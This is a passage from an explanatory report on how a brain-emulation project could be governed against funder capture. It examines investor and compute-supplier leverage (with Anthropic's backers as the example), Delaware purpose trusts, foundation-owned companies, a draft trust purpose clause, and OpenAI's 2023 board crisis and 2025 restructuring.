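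If the product would be worth minus 5 without the feature and plus 5 with it, the guardians let the company close, and society loses the 5 it could have had. The threat makes a difference unless the product would be harmful with or without the feature. Weiss concludes that guardians could resist all such pressure only if they put reducing risk above everything else, which would also be bad for society.

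The example depends on having a single investor and no reserve. With 18 months of cash, guardians could add the feature or look for someone else. The example also treats closure as harmless, but if an emulation project closed, its creditors might end up with the templates. Guardians who feared this would give in even sooner, so the reserve proposed earlier for keeping emulations running would also strengthen their bargaining position.

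The insect, mouse and human stages are natural points for investors to stop and renegotiate. A charter can limit what investors gain by renegotiating if it fixes the terms of the next payment in advance and lets independent testers decide whether the project qualifies for it. Those terms should never give investors control of the protected decisions.

### When the funder also supplies the computers

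Companies that sell computing power have the money and good reason to invest in their customers. Anthropic, for example, raised billions from Google and Amazon before its listing in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus, which gives Amazon 14.6 percent of the shares after the listing and Google 13.4 percent, before any extra shares that the banks could sell. All of these shares are non-voting, but both companies also have contracts with Anthropic.

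#### Google

Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts filed with the stock market regulator let Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. Just before the listing, $20 billion was still on offer. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares, which counted towards that sum and left $10 billion subject to conditions.

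An emulation project could meet a revenue target most quickly by running more copies or giving a rich customer exclusive access, which are both protected decisions. Its funders should pay for scientific results instead, such as a mouse model that passes an outside test.

#### Amazon

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on both companies' filings. It put $8 billion into notes that could convert into shares and $10 billion into non-voting stock, and another $15 billion was still available. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud service by April 2036, about six times what Amazon had invested. Anthropic also received 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through cloud companies' marketplaces. Amazon is therefore a shareholder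 in Anthropic, a supplier to it and a route to its customers, and it also competes with Anthropic.

A charter that caps a funder's stake should specify whether the cap includes converted notes, shares held by affiliates and shares bought later. Rijo reports that a contract caps Amazon's stake at 12 percent, yet the prospectus lists it at 14.6 percent. Either the cap covers only some of Amazon's shares or the parties changed it.

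#### Broadcom

The chip company Broadcom has the most complicated position. A Reuters story on KSL, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, describes a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of computing capacity. Broadcom agreed to lend up to $42 billion of this, about a third, through notes that could convert into shares. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay the rent and never receives cash. Broadcom adds interest to the debt at 9 percent a year, or 13 percent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach.

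Some defaults would make much of the remaining rent due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's two roles. Broadcom took on a third role in November, when it bought about $1 billion of shares.

Other lenders will own some of the machines. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If an emulation ran on machines owned this way, the guardians might have to plead with the lenders on its behalf.

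#### How much influence this gives

A supplier can have leverage over a project without owning any of it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a SpaceX filing that describes a contract to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. An AI company might find other computers in that time, but an emulation project might have to pause every running copy while it looked for a host that the guardians trusted.

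Zinner points out that there is no public evidence that any of these suppliers has used its contracts to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic also has some protection because it buys from several suppliers, and Broadcom, which expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027, would suffer if the relationship failed. The listing and the private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, more than the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months from October 2026. But Anthropic's commitments total about $900 billion, and it will have to keep growing to pay them.

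Revenue growth has made these fixed bills bearable so far. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of revenue a year later. An emulation project with no revenue could not rely on such growth. It should avoid contracts that charge for unused computers, keep at least two hosts able to run its templates, and refuse loans that the lender can cancel over a lease dispute.

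### Signs that a funder is gaining control

Weiss suggests asking which of a company's backers it could least afford to lose. The guardians should ask this every few months, and they need to see every contract in full to answer it. These signs should worry them:

- **One source of survival.** A single funder provides more than half of next year's money, or the only computers that can run the templates.
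- **Too little time.** The project's cash would run out before it could find another funder. Twelve months is a reasonable minimum, and a project that depends on one host needs more.
- **Charter changes as a condition.** A funder will pay only if the project weakens a veto, removes a cap or replaces a guardian. OpenAI's 2024 round had a condition of this kind.
- **Spreading vetoes.** An investor who could once block only a sale of the company can now block budgets, senior appointments or money from anyone else.
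- **Linked defaults.** If the project misses one payment, the same company can call in a loan, end a lease and claim shares.
- **Votes in waiting.** Notes and non-voting shares would give a funder, or whoever buys from it, a large block of votes if they converted.
- **Commercial milestones.** The next payment depends on sales, or on using more of the funder's own equipment.
- **Access to the machines.** The funder's staff hold encryption keys, or can enter the computer room without the guardians' permission.
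- **Decisions made in advance.** Managers check what the funder will accept before they bring a proposal to the guardians. The guardians may then never need to use their veto, because the proposals that the funder dislikes no longer reach them.

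## Choosing a purpose trust or foundation as owner

An emulation project has no investors to satisfy while donors are paying for the insect stage, so its founders can give every voting share to an owner that has no reason to sell. In the United States that owner would usually be a purpose trust. In northern Europe it would more likely be a foundation, a legal body with its own board and no shareholders or members. According to Oregon State Bar (2025), such ownership lets the people who make business decisions plan for the long term, because they do not gain directly when profits rise. The drawback is that nobody with money at stake is overseeing them.

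### Setting up a trust in Delaware

Under the traditional common law, a non-charitable trust is invalid unless it has an identifiable beneficiary. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law, makes an exception for purpose trusts but limits them to 21 years. If the first human template is at least twenty years away, such a trust might expire just as it became useful. Some states allow longer terms. Delaware is widely seen as the leader, according to the *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) by Morris Nichols, a Delaware law firm with an interest in saying so.

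The founder signs a trust deed and transfers shares to the trustees. The deed states the trust's purpose and how trustees choose their successors, and it should also name an enforcer. The trustees legally own the shares but may use them only for that purpose. They vote for the company's directors and, if the charter gives the trust vetoes, decide whether to approve the protected decisions, but they do not run the laboratory.

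Delaware allows purpose trusts for almost any purpose. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which revised the statute in August 2025, requires only that the purpose is not "impossible of attainment". It also makes clear that people do not become beneficiaries just because the trust pays them to further its purpose. An emulation whose computers the trust paid for would therefore have no automatic right to see the accounts or sue the trustees. The deed can grant those rights, and an emulation project's deed should do so in case courts later recognise emulations as persons.

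#### The enforcer

The founder can act as enforcer or appoint others. A long-standing provision of the Delaware Code allows the founder to appoint people who have not yet been born. A founder might try to appoint a future emulation, but that would work only if the law treated the emulation as a person.

If no enforcer is left, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Anyone whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public can also ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. A template donor's family would probably qualify, but a worried journalist probably would not. The deed can take this right away and give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. If a founder did both and chose a friend as enforcer, no independent person could challenge the trustees.

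An emulation project should have two enforcers from separate institutions and pay them from a fund that the trustees do not control. The deed should leave outsiders free to petition the court and keep the statute's default rule that enforcers are fiduciaries, who must put the trust's purpose before their own interests.

#### Changing the purpose

A founder who gives shares to a purpose trust may still be able to change the trust's purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025), the founder, trustees and enforcers can together rewrite any term, even if the change defeats a main purpose of the trust. Any one of them can block the change by refusing, and a trustee who refuses is liable only for wilful misconduct. But a founder with the power to replace trustees and enforcers can replace anyone who refuses.

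The deed can rule out changes by this route, and for an emulation project it should. It should also bar an emulation of the founder from exercising the founder's powers. A founder whose brain had been scanned would be dead under present law, but the emulation might claim to be the founder, and whoever ran the computers could influence what it agreed to.

The purpose can then change only through the Court of Chancery. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) lets the court act if the purpose becomes unlawful or the trust would no longer serve any purpose. The property does not go back to the founder, and unless the deed provides otherwise, the court must redirect it in a way that fits the founder's aims.

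#### How long the trust can last

Shares can stay in a Delaware trust forever. The Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* requires most trusts to give up land after 110 years, but shares in a company that owns land do not count as land. The company, rather than the trust, should therefore own the project's buildings.

The rules may change during the trust's life. The 2025 changes apply to trusts that already existed. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes further changes a year later, which extended the rules on resignation to people who can appoint or remove trustees. Somebody should check the deed after every change.

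### Patagonia and Bosch: separating votes from money

In 2022 the Chouinard family transferred all of Patagonia's voting shares to a purpose trust and all of its non-voting shares to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental work. Bosch's founding family reached a similar result more slowly. It began giving its shares to nonprofit bodies in 1964 and announced the last transfers in 2020, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020). The percentages below come from that announcement, Bosch (2026) and Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years* (2022).

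| Company | Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 2% | 100% |
| Patagonia | Holdfast Collective | 98% | None |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand (voting trust) | None listed | 93% |
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Stiftung (charity) | 94% | None |
| Bosch | ERBO II (nonprofit founded by the family) | 5% | None |
| Bosch | Bosch family | 0.001% | 7% |
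| Bosch | The company itself | 1% | None |

Patagonia expected to pay the Holdfast Collective about $100 million a year, depending on how the business did. FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report* puts the total at $180 million after about three years, or about $60 million a year. The Holdfast Collective has no votes, so it can't vote for larger payments.

The Chouinard family guides both the trust and the Holdfast Collective, and its members also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. Close advisers help the family oversee the trust, which must approve board appointments and changes to the company's charter (Fortune, 2022). Patagonia's structure therefore separates legal bodies more than people, and it will be tested harder when the family is gone or divided. In an emulation project, nobody should serve on both the trust and the board of the company it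 supervises.

At Bosch, the charity has no influence over business strategy. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that the charity transferred its voting rights to keep philanthropy separate from business. The company spent €7.9 billion on research and development in 2025, about forty times the €195 million the charity gave out. An emulation project would need similar freedom to spend on research for decades.

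The voting trust's partners include executives from other companies, which can create conflicts of interest. One of them, Gerd Chrzanowski, left in March 2026 because the retail group he runs was increasingly in the same businesses as Bosch. Bosch called his departure a precaution. An emulation project should take the same precaution with a trustee whose employer might rent computers to the project or buy access to its templates.

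Companies without outside investors still face commercial pressure. In June 2026 Bosch's chief executive, Stefan Hartung, asked to leave "in close consultation with shareholders" (More and Orusov, *Bosch names Christian Fischer as CEO in unexpected leadership change*). Bosch had renewed his contract only the previous October, but profits had slumped in 2025. The company did not cite the slump as a reason for his departure, so the link is only a guess.

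Splitting votes from money can also help with American tax law, which heavily taxes most private charitable foundations if they and their insiders hold more than 20 percent of a company's votes. There is an exception for some companies that a foundation owns outright. A non-charitable trust avoids this limit but gives up a charity's tax advantages.

### Novo Nordisk: a foundation with outside investors

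The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy. Its shares carry extra votes, so it has about 77 percent of the votes with about 28 percent of the capital. Outside investors own most of the remaining capital.

In October 2025 the foundation used that control to replace most of the board. According to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*, the board wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep its membership stable, while the foundation wanted a much larger change. The chair, the vice chair and five independent directors agreed to leave. Only one shareholder-elected director, who was not independent, and four employee-elected directors remained.

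On 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair, along with a new vice chair and two other directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, already headed the foundation. Another candidate, Mikael Dolsten, did not stand for election. The foundation chose not to replace him and left the new board to nominate two more directors for a vote in March 2026.

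A foundation can act quickly, even when every independent director on the company's board disagrees. This would be useful if an emulation project's managers had captured its board, but dangerous if somebody had captured the foundation. Sørensen's two roles also mean that the head of the foundation now leads the company board that the foundation is supposed to supervise.

The dispute was about the pace of change at a company that had recently replaced its chief executive, according to Fortune (2025). It did not test whether the foundation would give up profit for its mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that the foundation rarely has to choose between the two. Its first objective is to give the company a stable basis, which it does by keeping control. Its other objectives are to fund medical research, Danish diabetes hospitals, and scientific,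 humanitarian and social causes. These all need dividends, so the foundation wants much the same thing as other shareholders.

An emulation project's guardians might have to refuse its most profitable offer, such as an army's offer to buy an exclusive licence. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with outside investors where guardians faced such a sharp conflict between mission and profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic (whose guardians are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust). Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can keep control of a company that has outside investors, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the mission costs those investors money.

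### Hershey: when the trustees wanted to sell

The Milton Hershey School Trust supports a school for children from poor families. It has about 80 percent of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company and chooses every director. Fried and Reiter describe the trustees as having a purely financial duty to keep money flowing to the school.

In July 2002 the trustees decided that this duty was a reason to sell the company. Most of the trust's wealth was in one stock, and a sale would let them spread the risk. Employees and residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, protested because they feared for the town. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, won a temporary court order against a sale. In September the trustees voted ten to seven to reject an offer of about $12.5 billion from the chewing gum company Wrigley.

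Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured the cost in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). They compared changes in Hershey's share price with those predicted from the wider market. The price rose by more than 25 percent on news of the possible sale and fell by nearly 12 percent after the trustees abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including roughly $850 million belonging to the trust. There is a strong case from their results that the school lost money, but their method does not measure how a sale might have harmed the town.

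The sale attempt also exposed a gap in the trust's purpose. Milton Hershey's deed protected the school, and the trustees could reasonably treat the company as an investment. A trust that existed "to fund brain research from the project's profits" would have the same gap, because its trustees might have a duty to sell the templates to the highest bidder. Founders who want the trust to keep control of emulations have to write that purpose into the deed.

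Fisher could intervene because state attorneys general supervise charitable trusts. A non-charitable purpose trust would depend mainly on its enforcer for supervision. Politicians would have fewer openings to interfere for electoral reasons, but the trust would lack a supervisor with public funding and the power to investigate.

### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation ownership for decades, mostly in Denmark, where it is common among large companies. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared listed Danish companies and found that those with foundation owners performed no worse than the others. The result was surprising because economists generally expect companies to waste money when no owner profits from preventing the waste.

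*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) used a larger set of Danish company records and found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often, changed owners less often and survived longer. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of other companies.

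If the yearly risk stayed constant, those figures would mean about 1.3 percent of foundation-owned companies disappear each year, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. At the lower rate, a project would have a 77 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 28 percent chance of lasting a century. At the higher rate, the chances would be 32 percent and well under 1 percent. Foundation ownership would then make a great difference to a project whose first human template might be a century away.

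But founders usually give foundations a business that is already profitable, often after running it for decades, so companies that fail early seldom come under foundation ownership. Foundations also seldom sell, so their companies are less likely to disappear through a takeover, which can end a company's separate existence even if it has not failed. Researchers can compare companies of similar size, age and industry, but they cannot easily measure the founder's judgement or the quality of the business at the time of the gift. The results therefore make it unlikely that foundation ownership ruins a good company, but they do not show that it would rescue a laboratory with no product. Survival is also a poor measure of whether a company kept to its mission.

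Henry Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) avoided part of this problem in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* by comparing just over 100 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another. Companies performed better when the foundation was more distant from the company's managers, for example because different people sat on the two boards. This may be because better-run companies chose to separate their boards, but the result is another reason to be wary of Novo Nordisk's new arrangement.

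### Alcor: holding assets for people who cannot act

Nobody has yet looked after human templates. The nearest comparison is cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Morris Nichols lists the upkeep of a "cryogenically preserved person" among the popular uses of Delaware purpose trusts.

In the 1970s nine bodies thawed in a vault at Chatsworth, California, after a cryonics society that relied partly on continuing payments from relatives ran out of money to maintain them. Alcor, an Arizona nonprofit, instead asks its members to fund their preservation in full in advance, usually through life insurance. In 1997 it created a separate Patient Care Trust to hold the money for long-term storage, so that the organisation could not spend it on salaries or new equipment. In recent years about $115,000 of the roughly $220,000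 minimum for preserving a whole body has gone into the trust.

At a return of 2 percent a year after inflation, $115,000 provides $2,300 a year, which might keep a body in liquid nitrogen but would not run an emulation. On the earlier estimate, even an emulation running at a thousandth of natural speed would cost $35,000 to $140,000 a year, so each would need a fund of $1.75 million to $7 million. A paused template is a stored file and would be much cheaper to keep. The reserve should therefore first guarantee secure storage for every template, then running time for as many emulations as it can afford.

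Alcor's trust protects the money better than it protects the patients' choices. Alcor cares for the bodies and would have to decide when to attempt revival. The patients cannot complain, and nobody has been revived, so all we know is that the trust can pay for storage. An emulation project's trust should hold the reserve and a set of the encryption keys, so that it could move the templates if the company failed or mistreated them. Donors' families should choose one trustee, since they have a personal reason to check.

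### A purpose clause for an emulation project

The deed's purpose clause tells trustees when to refuse a protected decision, and gives an enforcer something to hold them to. A Delaware lawyer would need to adapt this draft:

> 1. The trustees hold the Company's voting shares to support research on brain emulation and to prevent anyone from gaining lasting, unaccountable control of human emulations. If these aims conflict, the second takes priority.
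> 2. An "emulation" is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain, or of human brains in general, closely enough to behave as such a brain would. The term includes stored, paused and unfinished versions, whatever method produced them. Testers independent of the Company decide doubtful cases.
> 3. The trustees may consent to a decision listed in the Schedule only if they record how it serves the aims in paragraph 1. The Company's need for money is not a sufficient reason.
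> 4. Nobody may transfer an emulation, or exclusive access to one, except to a custodian who accepts the duties in this deed. The trustees must protect emulations from avoidable suffering and deletion, whether the law treats them as property or as persons.
> 5. If the trustees can no longer carry out paragraph 1, they must transfer the trust's property to [named body] for the most similar purpose available. No founder, director, investor or trustee may receive it.
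> 6. Nobody may modify this deed under section 3342 of Title 12. The trustees and all the enforcers may together amend the Schedule, but may remove a decision from it only with the Court of Chancery's approval.

The Schedule would list the ten protected decisions. They are separate from the purpose so that the list can be updated as the technology changes without altering the purpose, which should stay fixed.

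#### Too loose

Suppose the clause says only that the trust exists "to ensure that brain emulation benefits humanity". A defence ministry offers to pay all the project's debts in return for exclusive use of its first template. The trustees, worried about bankruptcy, decide that humanity will benefit if a friendly government has the technology before a hostile one. An enforcer could call this a bad decision but would struggle to prove that it breached the trust's terms. The court would have little reason to revise the purpose, because trustees can almost always claim to be benefiting humanity somehow.

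Patagonia's purpose is just as broad. Its *Work in Progress Report* (2025) says the company exists "to save our home planet" and that those words are in its legal charter. A broad purpose may do little harm while the founder's family agrees on what it means, but strangers will eventually have to interpret an emulation project's deed, perhaps a century after its founders signed it.

Under the draft, the ministry's offer would fail unless the ministry accepted a custodian's duties, and the trustees could not rely on the debts as their reason. They might still invent a better reason, but they would have to write it down, and the enforcers could challenge it.

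#### Too tight

Now suppose the trust exists "to hold all the Company's shares and prevent the sale of any template made from an electron microscope scan of a named donor". The ministry could still take an exclusive licence, since that is not a sale. If the company switched to another kind of microscope, or built a generic emulation from many people's brains, the clause would not cover the result.

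The tight clause would also block decisions that the founders would have wanted. The trustees could not let the company issue even non-voting shares to investors for the human stage. If the company were failing, they could not approve a sale of its templates to a careful custodian, so creditors might get the templates instead. If the company closed, the trust would have no shares to hold or sales to prevent, and the Court of Chancery would have to work out what the founders had wanted from a clause that mentioned only shares, sales and microscopes.

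## Choosing a nonprofit parent: the record of OpenAI

Founders can put a nonprofit, rather than a purpose trust, above the company. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had a nonprofit parent since 2019, when it opened a for-profit arm to raise money. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him within five days. We know a good deal from later court testimony about why the board used its strongest power and why the dismissal failed.

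### How a nonprofit controls a company

A nonprofit can make a surplus and own a profitable company, but it has no owners to receive the money. It may pay fair salaries and fees. If a charity closes, its remaining assets normally go to another charity.

A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers without managing the organisation itself, and that it may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony described ordinary nonprofit law.

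Between 2019 and 2025, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also managed its for-profit arm, which gave the nonprofit more control than the usual right to choose a company's board. Investors had a capped claim on profits and no vote in choosing the nonprofit's board. The directors chose their own successors, so no outsider could vote them out.

State attorneys general supervise charities, as the Hershey case showed. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), the office has primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets and making sure charities follow their founding documents. Its oversight includes nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states.

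State supervision is the main advantage of a nonprofit parent over a non-charitable purpose trust. But the company underneath is not a charity, so the state supervises it mainly through the parent. If the parent gives up control of the company, the state loses much of its supervision too.

### The crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Employees were waiting to sell some of their shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

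Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman and sent it only to the independent directors, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

#### Thursday 16 and Friday 17 November

Sutskever and the three outside directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and told him on Friday. They also removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They were entitled to do this because four of six directors are a majority and no investor had a right to be consulted.

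The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Microsoft heard about the decision only minutes before the public did. Altman testified at trial that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute" their decision, according to Lopatto's report in The Verge.

Brockman resigned that day. Staff questioned Sutskever about the dismissal at a hurriedly arranged meeting. *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*, by Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues, reports that some employees already doubted whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Microsoft could not overrule the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology. The share sale was also in doubt, because Thrive had not yet paid and could withdraw.

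#### Saturday 18 November

The board could refuse to reconsider, look for a permanent chief executive or negotiate a merger. It contacted Anthropic, which at first expressed "excitement" about merging, according to Sutskever's deposition as reported by Drew in The Information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, might then have run both companies. The merger did not happen, and even if the two boards had agreed to it, they could not have made OpenAI's staff stay.

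Investors pressed for Altman's return. Meanwhile, Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, according to The American Bazaar's report on testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Courthouse News reported that Nadella wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

#### Sunday 19 November

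Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate. The board, again acting within its power, decided against reinstating Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming company Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

Until then, an employee who wanted to leave with Altman had no particular company to join. Microsoft could now offer a job, computers and legal access to the technology the employee already worked on.

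#### Monday 20 November

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. The employees had no votes, and the board could lawfully ignore them. But they were free to resign, and California law generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

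OpenAI's employees also had money at stake, because the share sale was unlikely to go ahead at the same price if most of the staff left. Some investors considered suing, but their grounds were weak because OpenAI had warned them in writing that its mission came before their profits.

If the staff had left, the directors would have kept their seats, the nonprofit and its charter, but they would have had little left to control.

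#### Tuesday 21 November

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The directors gave way without a court order or a vote by investors. The share sale later went ahead, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

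### Why the power to dismiss did not hold

Sutskever said at the trial in May 2026 that he reversed his position because he feared the instability caused by the dismissal would destroy OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). His reason concerned the consequences of the dismissal, so he could still have believed everything in the memo.

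Some people think the board's main mistake was poor communication. Nadella testified that its members gave no clear reasons for dismissing Altman, and called their handling of it "amateur city". In 2024, a law firm hired by OpenAI similarly found that the old board had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond.

The directors had a reason for secrecy. McCauley testified that they doubted they could trust what Altman told them. A long inquiry would have given him time to organise support. After the dismissal, they heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing it as an "evil coup". But the directors could have prepared a fuller explanation in secret and published it on Friday afternoon.

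Others think the decision to dismiss Altman was itself wrong. The law firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. The firm was working for the board that replaced the one it was judging. Murati's testimony supports the original directors' account of Altman's conduct. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati's concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Yet Murati signed the letter calling for his return, so even a witness to the conduct thought losing him was worse than keeping him.

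The third explanation is that the structure was badly designed. The board was supposed to resist pressure from investors, but it depended on executives for information. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves because the profit incentive is too strong. They had lost the dispute and had reason to blame the structure, but the events fit their account. Investors had no votes, so the pressure came through employees' shares, the company's dependence on a supplier's computers, and a competing job offer to its employees.

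Design seems the most important of the three. A better explanation might have kept some employees on the board's side, but it would not have changed Microsoft's licence or guaranteed the share sale. Better preparation could still have helped. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had a new chair ready when it announced it would replace most of the company's board. Novo Nordisk's scientists also could not all move to a supplier already licensed to make its drugs.

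### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to run charitable programmes. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after objections from former employees, charities and others. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated further changes, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025.

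#### Who owns it

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is called OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation started with 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

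Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in a 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the later restructuring, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the Foundation's stake was by then worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the Foundation could have had more. Both may be right, since the Foundation could have enough money for its mission and still have received less than a fair price.

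Microsoft's licence had excluded artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), but the restructuring also ended that exclusion. An emulation project that excludes human templates from a licence therefore needs to stop its managers from trading the exclusion away in a later deal.

Microsoft had also obtained rights that did not depend on owning shares. It could place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and could eventually have one there for every ten of OpenAI's own. It could also take part in major decisions that affected Microsoft's use of the technology.

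#### Who controls it

The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this power is separate from the Foundation's 26 percent stake, so the Foundation could sell every ordinary share and still choose the board.

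Shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, reports that removal takes a two-thirds vote and that shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share has one vote, the investors holding the other 74 percent would need about nine-tenths of their votes, including Microsoft's, to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

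Under the California memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create most kinds of new stock that can vote for directors
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

The memorandum's list doesn't include licences. A sale clause in a start-up's certificate often covers an exclusive licence of nearly all its technology, but it might not cover a narrower licence.

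#### Who decides on safety

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they must balance the two, as in any public benefit corporation. A dispute about whether something is a safety issue could therefore decide whether directors can consider shareholders' interests.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. An unpublished contract gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a company director but can attend all the company's board meetings. The other members can sit on both boards.

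#### What the states required

California and Delaware imposed about 20 conditions, most of them common to both states. Apart from the powers above, the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, have a majority of independent directors, and give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation decides. Within a year, a second Foundation director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Senior staff must meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter.

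The Foundation must give the states 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The notice does not give the states a veto, but they could go to court during the 21 days. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's directors decide whether to give up the Class N stock altogether. An investor can take control of OpenAI only if the directors agree.

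### What has happened since

Musk, an early donor who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins and lost in May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. The trial produced useful evidence about the new controls but did not test how well they worked, since the dispute was mostly about OpenAI's earlier promises and deals.

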